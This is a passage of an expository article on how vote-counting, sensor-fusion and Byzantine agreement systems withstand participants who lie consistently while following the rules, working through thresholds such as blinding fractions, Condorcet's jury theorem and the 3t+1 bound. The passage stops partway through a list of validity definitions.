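# How systems that aggregate reports withstand participants who lie consistently but follow the rules

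## Who reports, who lies and what it means to follow the rules

Elections, sensor networks, online ratings, forecasting pools and groups of AI models that vote on an answer all combine several participants' reports on the same matter into one result. Some of the reports will be false. Statisticians have long had methods for sources that err by chance, and since about 1980 computer scientists have worked on machines that may fail in any way. A different problem arises when a participant reports on time, fills in the form correctly and tells everyone the same falsehood. Stricter enforcement of the rules does not help, because this participant has broken none of them.

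### Twenty sensors and one radio channel

A small example from radio engineering contains all the parts. A licensed channel is either busy or idle at a given moment, and devices without a licence may use it while it is idle. A single device listening alone often gets this wrong, so 20 sensors listen, and each sends a yes-or-no report on whether the channel is busy. (Twenty witnesses telling a court whether the traffic light was red would do equally well.)

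A sensor's *signal* is what it privately observes, and its *report* is what it submits. The *aggregator* is the rule, person or program that turns the 20 reports into one answer; radio engineers call it the fusion centre. An honest sensor reports its signal, which is right with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.9, about 18 of 20 honest sensors will typically be right. The number of participants is *n* (here 20), the largest number of liars the designer allows for is *t*, and the fraction who lie is *β*.

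Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, simulates networks of this size and uses different letters for a sensor's decision and the report it sends. A sensor lies by sending a report that differs from its decision, and the aggregator can't see the change.

*Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2015) describes two reasons for a sensor to lie about whether a channel is in use. It can report "busy" when the channel is idle to keep other devices away and have the channel to itself, or "idle" when the channel is busy to make other devices interfere with the licence holder.

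### A ladder of misbehaviour

False reports come from four sources, which make a ladder if one orders them by how little constrains the error.

Independent noise is the least severe case. An honest sensor makes errors by chance, and its errors are unrelated to those of other sensors.

With shared error, the sensors are still honest, but one cause misleads many of them together. A hill might keep the transmission from reaching 12 of the 20 sensors. On that one occasion, their reports would look the same as those of 12 colluding sensors. Identical software can also cause shared error. Tixeuil warns in the lecture slides *Introduction to Robust Protocols* that a system built from replicated processors might not tolerate software bugs.

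A consistent liar submits reports according to a fixed false policy of its choice and otherwise does everything the procedure asks. It may not stay silent, send its report late, forge another participant's report, or send different versions to different recipients.

At the top is the Byzantine fault, which has no constraints. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), where the loyal generals of a besieging army follow an agreed algorithm and the traitors "may do anything they wish". A Byzantine sensor can do all that a consistent liar can. It can also fall silent, break the rules, or equivocate, which means sending different versions of one report to different participants. Equivocation was the surprise in this field. Engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty member, until Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in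 *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), showed that a processor sending inconsistent information could defeat any traditional three-processor design. (Without signed messages, agreement needs more than two-thirds of the participants to be honest.)

Whether a faulty component lies consistently affects how many faults a system can tolerate, as designers of flight-control computers found. Lincoln and Rushby (1993) objected in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model* that designs which treat every fault as the worst possible one need a lot of hardware for little protection. They sorted faults by what the receivers get. A manifest fault produces a missing or visibly corrupt value. A symmetric fault delivers the same wrong value to every receiver, which is what a consistent liar does. An arbitrary, or Byzantine, fault can deliver different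 values to different receivers. With six channels and one round of relayed messages, their algorithm can tolerate five manifest faults, two symmetric faults, or one arbitrary fault plus one symmetric fault.

Their classes describe behaviour, not motive. A processor that crashes halfway through sending, so that some receivers get a good value and others get nothing, counts as arbitrary even though nobody intended harm. Lincoln and Rushby dropped the older label "malicious" because they found the anthropomorphism unhelpful.

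Papers on sensor networks often use "Byzantine" for any node that falsifies its reports, and Zhang and colleagues treat "Byzantine attack" and "data falsification attack" as synonyms. When every sensor reports once to a single fusion centre, no sensor can equivocate, so much of what that literature calls Byzantine is consistent lying in the sense used here.

### What a rule can check

A procedure can test the form of a report by checking whether it arrived on time, has a valid signature, is a yes or a no, and is the same for every recipient. Faults that fail such tests are called manifest faults. The aggregator can't test whether the report matches the sensor's signal, because it has only the report.

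Better cryptography can't stop participants from lying about their inputs, as the standard definition of security shows. Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, explain this definition through an imaginary ideal world in which every party gives its input to an incorruptible outsider, who computes the result correctly and returns it. A real protocol is secure if no attacker can do more harm in it than in the ideal world. But parties in the ideal world still choose their inputs, and Lindell and Pinkas call that choice "arguably, a legitimate strategy". By this standard, a secure election protocol stops a coalition from influencing the outcome by any means except voting for its candidate, but it can't ensure that those votes are sincere.

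*Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2024) includes the same limit as a lemma, using corrupt parties who follow the protocol correctly but choose their own inputs. In the radio example, suppose 14 sensors report "busy" and six report "idle", and the designer has allowed for six liars. The six may be lying, or all 20 may be honest and six misheard. Every message is identical in the two cases, so the procedure gives the same answer in both, and that answer has to be acceptable in both. Exchanging more messages doesn't help, because the liars will pass them on exactly as honest sensors would.

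When half the participants lie, no procedure can guarantee the right answer, and *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (2026) states the proof in a single line. Suppose every sensor receives a perfect signal, and ten report "busy" while ten report "idle". A reasonable procedure should return "busy" if the first ten are honest and "idle" if the other ten are. But it receives the same 20 reports in both cases, so it cannot guarantee the right answer in both. The result holds even if a trusted party has distributed cryptographic keys beforehand, and even if the liars follow the protocol and only misreport their signals.

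Noise makes liars harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues point out that weak and malicious sensors affect the reports in similar ways, since both are sometimes wrong and sometimes disagree with the other sensors. At p = 0.9, an aggregator that expelled every sensor after one detected error would expel about two of every 20 honest sensors in the first round.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

People use "consistent liar" to mean at least three things, and each kind of consistency makes a liar easier for some defences to stop and harder for others.

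A liar may send the same false report to everyone. This defeats defences that look for mismatches between copies of a report, but it helps defences that count or average reports, because all recipients then use the same set.

The liar may keep the same policy over time. A test that repeats a question and checks for a changed answer will miss this kind of liar, but the consistency helps an aggregator that keeps a track record. Zhang and colleagues note that statistical analysis can pick out attackers who falsify with a constant probability, because their behaviour is steady. Some attackers in their survey try to avoid detection by estimating how suspicious they already look and reporting honestly until the suspicion has died down.

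Finally, the liar's claims may cohere with one another. This defeats cross-examination but makes it more effective to check claims against an *anchor* (a question whose true answer the aggregator already knows), because when claims are tightly linked, proving one false discredits the rest. Lamport and colleagues seem to have this sense in mind when they write "If the traitor lies consistently". In their three-general case, a treacherous lieutenant claims that the commander ordered a retreat. The same claim would fit a situation in which the commander is the traitor, so the loyal lieutenant cannot tell the two situations apart.

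A puzzle from Tixeuil shows how policy and coherence interact. The inhabitants of an island lie on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays and tell the truth on other days. Asked what today is, one of them answers "Saturday"; asked about tomorrow, "Wednesday". The answers contradict each other, so today must be a lying day and both answers are false. Today is therefore neither Saturday nor Tuesday, which leaves Thursday. The listener can detect the lie because the answers are inconsistent, and can then work out the day because the islanders lie on fixed days. If the islander had lied more carefully and answered "Friday" and "Saturday", the listener could not have detected the lie, because a truthful islander would give the same answers on a Friday.

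### Inverting, informed and fixed-claim liars

Consistent liars also differ in what they know and in how they use it.

An *inverting liar* knows no more than an honest participant and reports the opposite of its own signal. For example, a sensor whose signal indicates a busy channel reports "idle". An *informed liar* knows the truth, may coordinate with others, and reports whatever misleads most. For example, seven sensors that know for certain the channel is busy all report "idle". A *fixed-claim liar* reports the same thing whatever it observes, such as a sensor that always reports "busy".

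All three kinds of liar have counterparts in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. The "always adverse" attacker is the inverting liar, and the "always yes" and "always no" attackers make fixed claims. The "dependent" attackers come close to the informed liar. They exchange measurements before reporting to get a better idea of the channel's true state, so fewer of them can do the same damage. In the extreme version, they also know the honest sensors' measurements and the aggregator's rule.

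| Participant | Signal is "busy" | Signal is "idle" | Chance that the report is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | reports "busy" | reports "idle" | p |
| Inverting liar | reports "idle" | reports "busy" | 1 − p |
| Informed liar who always contradicts the truth | ignores the signal | ignores the signal | 0 |
| Fixed-claim liar ("busy") | reports "busy" | reports "busy" | the share of the time that the channel is busy |
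| Random answerer | tosses a coin | tosses a coin | 1/2 |

The random answerer in the last row, who is not a consistent liar, is the least useful participant in the table. In a classic logic puzzle, an island has one tribe that always tells the truth and another that always lies. If a stranger says of himself and his companion, "both of us are liars", he must be a liar, because no truth-teller could say it. His statement is therefore false, so his companion must be a truth-teller, and the listener has identified both of them from a lie. Tixeuil adds a third tribe whose members lie or tell the truth at random, and asks how to tell apart one member of each tribe with three yes-or-no questions.

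The first step is to find someone who is not random. If the three people are A, B and C, the questioner can ask B, "If I asked you whether A is the random one, would you say yes?" A truth-teller answers this correctly, and so does a liar, because he has to lie about the lie he would have told. No similar question works on the random person, but B's answer is useful even if B is random. If it is "yes", either A or B is random, so C is not. If it is "no", A is not random.

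Unlike islanders, sensors can receive wrong signals. If a sensor's signal is right with probability p and the sensor flips it with probability q, its report is right with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. That gives p for an honest sensor (q = 0) and 1 − p for an inverting liar (q = 1). At p = 0.9, the inverting liar is right one time in ten, but an aggregator that knows to reverse its reports learns as much from them as from those of an honest sensor. At q = 1/2, the report is right half the time whatever p is, so reversing it doesn't help. The fixed-claim liar's reports are equally uninformative, but they are constant, so an aggregator that has identified the liar can subtract their effect exactly. A coin-tosser's reports vary randomly, so their effect can't be subtracted this way. A saboteur who expects the aggregator to keep good records therefore has some reason to move q closer to 1/2.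 Kallas treats the flipping probability as something the attacker chooses, and his simulations include both 1.0 and 0.5.

### Agreement and truth

Whether participants can agree is a separate question from whether what they agree on is true. Lamport and colleagues made a similar distinction. They required that all loyal generals adopt the same plan, and that a few traitors be unable to make them adopt a bad one. They solved the problem of the common plan but declined to define a bad one, reasoning that under majority vote a few traitors can tip the decision only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad. This reasoning is fair for plans, but it does not carry over to facts, because if the channel is busy, "idle" is the wrong answer however evenly the honest sensors are split.

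*Agreement* means that all honest participants end with the same answer. *Validity* ties that answer to their inputs. A common version requires only that if all honest participants put in the same value, that value is the result. Constantinescu and colleagues show how weak this requirement can be with the example of a group that wants to agree on the temperature of a room. The honest members' thermometers differ slightly, so their inputs are never all the same, and the group may agree on a temperature that a corrupt member proposed without violating validity. Stricter versions keep the answer within the range of the honest inputs, but they don't rule out an error that those inputs share.

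Participants can agree completely and still accept a consistent liar's false value. When the sender has a symmetric fault, Lincoln and Rushby's algorithm guarantees that all good receivers settle on the value actually sent, which is the false one. In the radio example, a single trusted fusion centre makes agreement trivial because it produces only one answer. Sensors without a centre must reach agreement by exchanging reports with one another, and they may still agree on "idle" while the channel is busy.

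## Why random error averages out and lies do not

The oldest result on whether a group's answer will be true dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet argued that a large group of fairly unreliable judges can be almost infallible when it votes, as long as their mistakes are independent.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that n participants each choose between two answers, that each is right with the same probability p, and that one participant's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely. If n is odd there are no ties, and the majority is right with probability

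Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Each term is the chance that exactly k reports are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose those k reports. If p is above 1/2, the sum rises toward 1 as n grows.

Suppose each radio sensor is wrong 20% of the time. With three sensors, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two are right with probability 0.384, so the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. The majority is wrong 1.2% of the time with 11 sensors and about 0.1% of the time with 21.

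The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the reports to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many reports, the share that are correct settles near p, the probability that each one is correct, which is more than half. If p is 0.8, 21 sensors give 16.8 correct reports on average, which is 6.3 more than half, and the typical random variation is about 1.8. With 2,100 sensors, the margin is 100 times as large (630), but the variation is only ten times as large (about 18).

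Under these conditions, and if the two answers are equally likely beforehand, no other rule makes fewer errors than majority voting. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) includes a proof.

### Liars who know the truth and liars who don't

Now let a fraction β of the sensors lie. In a large group, the result depends on the expected share of correct reports, because chance variation around it becomes negligible.

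If the liars invert their signals, the share is (1 − β)p + β(1 − p). It exceeds one half by (1 − 2β)(p − 1/2), which is positive whenever β is below 1/2, however weak the honest signals are. These liars shrink the margin, but a larger group can make up for that.

Informed liars contribute no correct reports, so the share of correct reports is (1 − β)p. The majority then goes wrong once β passes 1 − 1/(2p), and this limit does depend on how good the honest signals are. It is 50% with perfect signals, 37.5% at p = 0.8, and only about 17% at p = 0.6. Inverting liars, by contrast, report the truth by accident whenever their signal is wrong, which happens one time in five at p = 0.8.

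At p = 0.8 and β = 0.4, the expected share of correct reports is 0.56 with inverting liars, which is above one half, but only 0.48 with informed ones. The next table shows the chance that the majority is right in groups of different sizes.

| Sensors | No liars | 40% inverting liars | 40% informed liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 65% | 51% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 78% | 40% |
| 105 | over 99.99% | 94% | 26% |
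| 1,005 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 2% |

Inverting liars make the group inefficient. With 42 of them, a group of 105 sensors does about as well as five honest sensors. With informed liars, enlarging the group at the same β makes the wrong answer more certain.

Liars who always make the same claim do harm only when that claim is false. If 40% of the sensors always report "busy", the expected share of correct reports is 88% when the channel is busy and 48% when it is idle.

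### When the reports carry no information

Other rules can work where majority voting fails. In the last example, "busy" reports make up 88% of the total when the channel is busy and 52% when it is idle. An aggregator that knows about the liars can choose to answer "busy" only when more than 70% of reports are "busy", and with enough sensors it will almost always be right. A stronger attack would make the reports look the same whether the channel is busy or idle. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) calculates how many liars this *blinding* takes.

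In their model each sensor sends one yes-or-no report and is a liar with probability β, independently of the others. The fusion centre knows β but not who the liars are, and the liars know only their own signals. Let P10 be the probability that a liar with an "idle" signal reports "busy", and P01 the probability that a liar with a "busy" signal reports "idle". If the channel is busy, the chance that any given report says "busy" is

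(1 − β)p + β[p(1 − P01) + (1 − p)P10].

If the channel is idle, it is

(1 − β)(1 − p) + β[(1 − p)(1 − P01) + pP10].

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2p − 1)[1 − β(P10 + P01)]. The first factor is positive because honest signals are better than chance. The second is zero when

β = 1/(P10 + P01).

At that fraction of liars, a "busy" report is exactly as likely on an idle channel as on a busy one, and the same holds for every possible set of reports. By Bayes' rule, the reports therefore don't change the odds that the channel is busy. No rule for combining them can do better than a guess from what the centre already knew, even with more computing power or more sensors with the same share of liars.

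The blinding fraction is smallest, at 1/2, when the liars always flip (P10 = P01 = 1). Liars who always report "busy" (P10 = 1, P01 = 0) blind the centre only if every sensor is one of them, and the same is true of coin-tossers (P10 = P01 = 1/2). The blinding fraction doesn't depend on the accuracy p, so more accurate honest sensors make the centre's answer more reliable below the fraction but don't raise the fraction.

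When more than half the sensors lie, they should not flip every signal, because a centre that knew they did could reverse the majority's answer. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2014) shows that, in large networks, flipping every signal does the most damage when fewer than half the sensors lie. When half or more lie, the most damaging policy is to flip 0s and 1s at rates that add up to 1/β, where β is the fraction of sensors that lie. For example, if 80% lie, each can flip 62.5% of its signals and leave the centre with no information.

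All this assumes that the liars don't know the truth. For informed liars, the same algebra gives a lower figure, 1 − 1/(2p), which is also the limit from the majority calculation. At p = 0.8 and β = 0.375, "busy" reports from honest sensors make up 50% of all reports when the channel is busy and 12.5% when it is idle. Informed liars who always contradict the truth add nothing when it is busy and 37.5% when it is idle, so the total is 50% either way. Above β = 0.375, they have to lie slightly less often to keep the totals equal, as inverting liars do above one half. At β = 0.4, they blind the centre by telling the truth one time in 20.

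When there are more than two possible answers, liars who don't know the truth must make up a larger share of participants to render the reports useless. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (Nadendla and Han, 2013) studies liars who replace their signal with one of the other possible values. If there are Q values, a fraction β of participants lie, and each liar picks evenly among the wrong values, a signal reaches the centre intact with probability 1 − β and turns into any particular other value with probability β/(Q − 1). These probabilities are equal, and the reports carry no information, when β = (Q − 1)/Q, which is 75% for four possible answers and 90% for ten. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) lists this fraction alongside the 1/2 for yes-or-no reports,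 and contrasts both with the one-third limit in the Byzantine generals problem, where traitors can also tell different participants different things.

The higher figure does not always hold, though. If half the sensors know the truth but report the same wrong answer, the centre has two equally well-supported candidates, whatever the value of Q.

The results also depend on the centre having only one round of direct reports. Yang and colleagues cite a design in which each sensor also sends a copy of its message through one other sensor. Under certain conditions, that network goes blind only if every sensor lies. An aggregator that sees many rounds can also gather evidence about who lies.

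### Random and worst-case errors in codes

Engineers who send data over noisy lines also distinguish random errors from deliberate ones. A sender adds redundant bits to a message, the line flips some of the bits, and the receiver tries to recover the message. A yes-or-no vote is the simplest case, a one-bit message sent n times.

*Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels* (Alrabiah and Guruswami, 2026) describes the two models of error on which coding theory developed. In Claude Shannon's 1948 model, the channel flips each bit at random with probability f. The best achievable rate (message bits per bit sent) is then 1 − h(f), where h(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f). This rate is about 0.28 at f = 0.2 and 0.03 at f = 0.4, and it reaches zero only at f = 1/2. In Richard Hamming's 1950 model, an adversary chooses which bits to flip, up to a fraction f of them, and the receiver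 must recover the message every time. No code with a positive rate can do this once f reaches 1/4.

An adversary who flips half the places where two codewords differ produces a string equally far from both, so the receiver can't tell which one the sender meant. To withstand an adversary who flips a fraction f of the places, any two codewords must therefore differ in more than 2f of them. At any one position, some codewords have a 0 and the rest have a 1, so in a large set at most about half of all pairs differ there. The average pair then differs in at most about half its places, so 2f has to stay below 1/2, which gives the limit of a quarter. Unlike a longer message, a vote can withstand nearly half of its reports being false, because it needs only two codewords, all zeros and all ones, which differ in every place.

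Shannon determined the best rate for random errors at the start of coding theory. The best rate for worst-case errors is still unknown when the fraction of errors is below 1/4. Alrabiah and Guruswami improved an upper bound on it that had been the benchmark for nearly five decades.

The adversary does more harm than chance with the same number of flips because it knows which flips will do the most damage. Without that knowledge, it loses most of its advantage. *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors* (2009) describes two ways to recover Shannon's rate. The sender and receiver can choose the code using secret random numbers they share, so the adversary doesn't know which flips matter. Alternatively, the receiver can accept a short list of candidate messages instead of one.

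Hidden randomness also helps against lying sensors. In *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors*, Kosut and Tong consider sensors that have already agreed on a long message, which a fusion centre collects by polling them one at a time. The centre asks one sensor for a piece of the message, sorts all possible pieces into bins at random, and then asks several other sensors which bin the true piece is in. It draws new bins for each check, so a liar can't choose a false piece in advance that will fall into the right bin. As long as fewer than half the sensors are liars, the centre can collect the message at the same rate as if all were honest, because the checks' share of the transmission shrinks toward zero as the message gets longer.

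When half the sensors lie, the rate falls to zero, no matter how many questions the centre asks. The liars answer every question as honest sensors would if a false message were true, so the centre faces a tie, just as it would with ten "busy" reports and ten "idle" ones.

### Twenty questions with a liar

In the game of Twenty Questions, one player, Carole, thinks of an object, and the other, Paul, has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. In *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, Spencer and Winkler (1992) let Carole lie in up to a fraction r of her answers. They found a sharp limit on how large r can be if Paul is still to be certain of the object. The limit is 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2, depending on the rules of questioning.

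The limit is 1/4 if Carole sees all the questions before she answers any. Paul's list of questions then works like a code, since each object has its own string of true answers and each of Carole's lies flips a bit in that string.

If Paul can choose each question after hearing the earlier answers, the limit rises to 1/3. Carole can still tell a fixed number of lies over the whole game, whenever she likes. The limit comes from the case where three candidates are left. Every question that separates them puts two on one side and one on the other, and Carole gives the answer that fits the two, so each answer counts as a lie against only one candidate. After Q questions the three have at most Q lies against them in total, and Carole can arrange for two of them to have no more than Q/3 each. If she is allowed to lie in a third of her answers, both of those candidates remain possible.

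Carole is weakest when her lies must stay within the fraction r of her answers at every point in the game. The limit is then 1/2. With r = 0.4, her first two answers must be true, because one lie would make up at least half of her answers so far. In the adaptive game with 100 questions and r = 0.3, however, she could lie in all of her first 30 answers.

Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang (2022), in *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback*, explain that the adaptive game is the same problem as sending a message when the receiver can tell the sender, without error, what has arrived so far. Elwyn Berlekamp showed in 1964 that such feedback raises the worst-case limit from 1/4 to 1/3. Gupta and colleagues found that, for a message of k bits, the receiver needs to send back only on the order of log k bits, in a fixed number of rounds, to get as close to 1/3 as the designer chooses.

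Below these limits, the number of questions Paul needs grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of objects, provided he can ask any yes-or-no question. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar*, studied the case where he may ask only about single binary digits of a secret number and must submit all his questions in advance. Carole can then aim every lie at one digit. With 100 questions and ten lies, Paul has to ask about each digit 21 times to be sure that most of the answers are true, so he can settle only four digits, enough to tell 16 numbers apart.

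Random errors at the same 10% rate would do him much less harm. He could ask about each of 11 binary digits nine times, take the majority answer for each, and identify one number out of 2,048 about 99% of the time. A majority is wrong only if at least five of the nine answers are wrong, and random errors are spread over all the digits, so five seldom fall on the same one.

### Honest participants who make the same mistake

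Random errors do little damage because they are scattered, but honest participants can make the same error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that votes are independent just because voters don't influence one another. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and they may share habits of thought or sit in the same hot and noisy room. If one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

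*A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* uses the extreme case in which everyone votes alike to show that Condorcet's conclusion depends on independence. A million such voters are right with probability p, the same as a single voter. Following the majority is still the best available guess, but adding voters does not improve it.

In a milder and more realistic case, each radio sensor is right with probability 7/8 on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth day atmospheric conditions distort all the readings and each sensor is right with probability only 1/8. Averaged over all days, a sensor is right 80% of the time, as in the first example. But the majority in a large network is right on the good days and wrong on the bad ones, so its accuracy approaches 90% and goes no higher. Under the theorem that the encyclopedia entry recommends in place of Condorcet's, majority accuracy tends to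 the probability that shared circumstances make each participant more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the probability that they make right and wrong equally likely.

Dietrich and List describe the same limit for courts in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. In their model, the defendant's guilt or innocence affects the jurors' votes only through the evidence they all share. Adding jurors makes the verdict a more reliable reading of that evidence, so when the evidence is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

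Copying has the same effect, even when nobody lies. The encyclopedia entry mentions a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability c and otherwise votes independently. If the leader is wrong, the expected share of correct votes among the others is (1 − c)p, which is the formula for informed liars with c in place of β. At p = 0.8, the majority of a large group is wrong once more than 37.5% of its members copy the leader. Groups of AI models that share training data can go wrong in the same way.

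The thresholds therefore depend at least as much on whether errors are independent as on whether participants intend harm. A liar that reports the opposite of what it observes intends harm, but its errors are as scattered as an honest sensor's, and a majority vote can tolerate nearly half the group being such liars. Honest people who share a mistaken source can do more damage with fewer members. The source may itself be a liar. One of the encyclopedia's examples of a task where people are usually wrong is judging guilt when the witnesses seem honest but are lying. A single such witness, who has no vote, can mislead a whole jury of honest voters.

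## What Byzantine agreement guarantees and what it leaves open

A jury or a fusion centre receives every report directly. Without such a common listener, a dishonest participant can equivocate by telling different participants different things, and the participants may not all have the same set of reports to count. Byzantine agreement protocols let honest participants settle on one answer by exchanging messages, whatever the others do, as long as the others are few enough.

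### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to a single sender. A commanding general sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to his lieutenants, who can then talk among themselves. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. A group that can do this for one sender can repeat it with each member as the sender. Every loyal general then has the same list of reports, one from each general, and can take the majority.

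Three generals can't guarantee agreement if one may be a traitor and messages are oral, meaning that the sender completely controls their contents. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants, A and B, to attack. B is a traitor and tells A that the commander said to retreat. A must still attack, because a loyal lieutenant must obey a loyal commander.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders A to attack and B to retreat. B is loyal and truthfully tells A, "he said retreat". A has received the same two messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, B, who has heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from A, must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants obey different orders.

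Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of this kind of informal argument, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. For a rigorous proof, they refer to Pease and colleagues, who show the task stays impossible even with unlimited rounds of messages.

The limit carries over to larger groups. If nine participants could withstand three traitors, three generals could each play the parts of three participants. One traitor among the generals would then control only three of the nine, so the three generals could withstand one traitor, which is impossible. Agreement by oral messages therefore needs at least 3t + 1 participants to withstand t traitors. Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit holds even if the generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another, since a commander could use "one o'clock" to mean attack and "two o'clock"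 to mean retreat.

Four generals are enough to withstand one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant repeats it to the other two. Each then follows the majority of the three versions he has heard, or retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has at least two true copies of the order, so he follows it. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and repeat what he told them, so they have the same three versions and make the same decision. To withstand t traitors, the generals need t + 1 rounds of messages. In later rounds, they report what one general said another had said.

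### What signatures change

In the three-general case, a traitorous commander can equivocate by giving the lieutenants different orders, and a traitorous lieutenant can misquote the commander. The problem arises only because both are possible. Each lieutenant could simply obey the order he received if the commander couldn't equivocate, and lieutenants who couldn't misquote him could catch him equivocating by comparing their orders.

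Unforgeable signatures prevent participants from misquoting one another. In the signed version of the protocol, the commander signs his order, and each lieutenant who receives it adds his own signature and passes it on. A commander who sends "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other is exposed, because both lieutenants receive two contradictory orders that only he could have signed. They apply the same fixed rule to the same pair of orders, so they take the same action.

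A traitor might hold back a second signed order and show it to only one loyal lieutenant at the last moment. The protocol prevents this by having lieutenants accept an order in the last round only if it carries t + 1 signatures. At least one of the signers is then loyal and has already sent the order to everybody else.

With signatures, the generals can agree on what a single sender said, no matter how many of them are traitors. But signatures, like other cryptography, don't stop a participant from lying about its own value.

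### Why one half is the limit

In a *synchronous* network, every message arrives within a known time. If participants also sign their messages, all honest participants can obtain the same list of n reports. They then need a rule for turning that list into an answer. The rule is usually required to satisfy *strong validity*, which means that if all honest participants submit the same value, that value must be the answer. Taking the majority satisfies this whenever n is at least 2t + 1, because the honest participants then outnumber the liars.

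No rule can guarantee strong validity when n = 2t. The tie from *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI*, with ten "busy" reports and ten "idle" ones, proves this. Either half may be lying, and strong validity requires opposite answers in the two cases, even though every message is the same. Randomizing the rule doesn't help, because each answer has the same probability in both cases, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

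The liars in this proof break no rule, so consistent lying alone is enough to set the limit at one half. In a synchronous network, the stricter limit of one third arises when participants can equivocate and nobody can authenticate their messages.

*All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of reasoning into a general test for synchronous networks, called the containment condition. A validity requirement is achievable only if, for every set of n reports of which up to t may be false, there is at least one answer that would be acceptable whichever participants turn out to be honest. Where signatures are available, any requirement that passes this test is achievable.

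### When messages may be late

Real networks sometimes stall. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1984) studies networks between the extremes of prompt delivery and no time limit. In the version now standard, messages may take arbitrarily long until some unknown moment, after which they arrive within a fixed time. Until that moment, a participant can't tell a silent liar from an honest participant whose message is slow. It has to be ready to decide after hearing from only n − t participants, because the other t may be liars who never send anything.

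With nine sensors and up to three liars, six reports may not be enough to choose an answer that is sure to satisfy strong validity. Suppose three reports are "busy" and three are "idle". The three sensors that reported "idle" may be liars, and the three that have not reported may be honest sensors that observed "busy". All six honest sensors would then have observed "busy", and strong validity would require that answer. But the liars may instead be the three that reported "busy", and the other six may all have observed "idle", in which case strong validity would require "idle".

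Adding a tenth sensor solves the problem. Seven reports arrive, at least four of them honest, so if all the honest sensors observed the same thing, that observation has a majority. In general, strong validity in such a network requires n to be greater than 3t. Signatures don't lower this threshold, because nobody in the example forged or misquoted anything.

In *On the Validity of Consensus*, Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) built a general theory on this ambiguity. In their smallest example, a participant with input 0 hears from a second participant, whose input is 1, but not from a third. The third may be faulty and silent, or it may be honest but slow, with an input of 0, while the second is "faulty, but behaves correctly". The first participant has to decide without knowing which is true, so its decision must be acceptable in both cases.

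Civit and colleagues call two assignments of inputs to honest participants *similar* if they share at least one participant and every shared participant has the same input in both. A validity property is achievable only if a finite computation can take any n − t reports and find an answer that is acceptable under every assignment similar to them. If n is greater than 3t, every property that meets this condition is achievable, and a single protocol works for all of them. The participants first agree on a list of n − t reports and then run the computation on that list to get the answer.

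If n is 3t or less, no useful property is achievable, even with signatures. Suppose nine participants form three groups of three, A, B and C. A and B must be able to decide without C when C is silent, and B and C must be able to decide without A when A is silent. Now suppose the members of B lie and messages between A and C are slow. B behaves towards A as it would if C were silent, and towards C as it would if A were silent. If the two decisions could ever differ, A and C would now disagree. The protocol must therefore always reach the same decision, whatever the inputs, which makes the reports unnecessary. B's signatures on its contradictory messages would expose it, but only when A and C compared those messages, after they had already decided.

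This last argument depends on liars equivocating, and the earlier one with six reports depends on the possibility that they stay silent, but a consistent liar does neither. If a designer knew that every liar was consistent, honest participants could wait for all n reports. They would then all hold the same list, and 2t + 1 participants would be enough, even in a slow network without signatures.

Designers rarely know whether a network will be synchronous, and designing for both cases can reduce the number of liars a protocol tolerates. In a synchronous network with signatures, a protocol can tolerate any number of liars below n if the group must get the answer right only when all its members are honest and unanimous. Constantinescu and colleagues found that if the same protocol must also work when messages are slow and nobody lies, it can tolerate liars in the synchronous case only if they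 are fewer than half of the group.

### Five meanings of a valid answer

The limits above are limits on achieving particular guarantees, and the guarantees differ a good deal in how much they protect. Five of the main ones are:

- *Weak validity*: if all n participants are honest and all put in the same value, that value is the answer.
- *Strong validity*: if all honest participants put in the same value, that value is the answer, whatever the liars put in.
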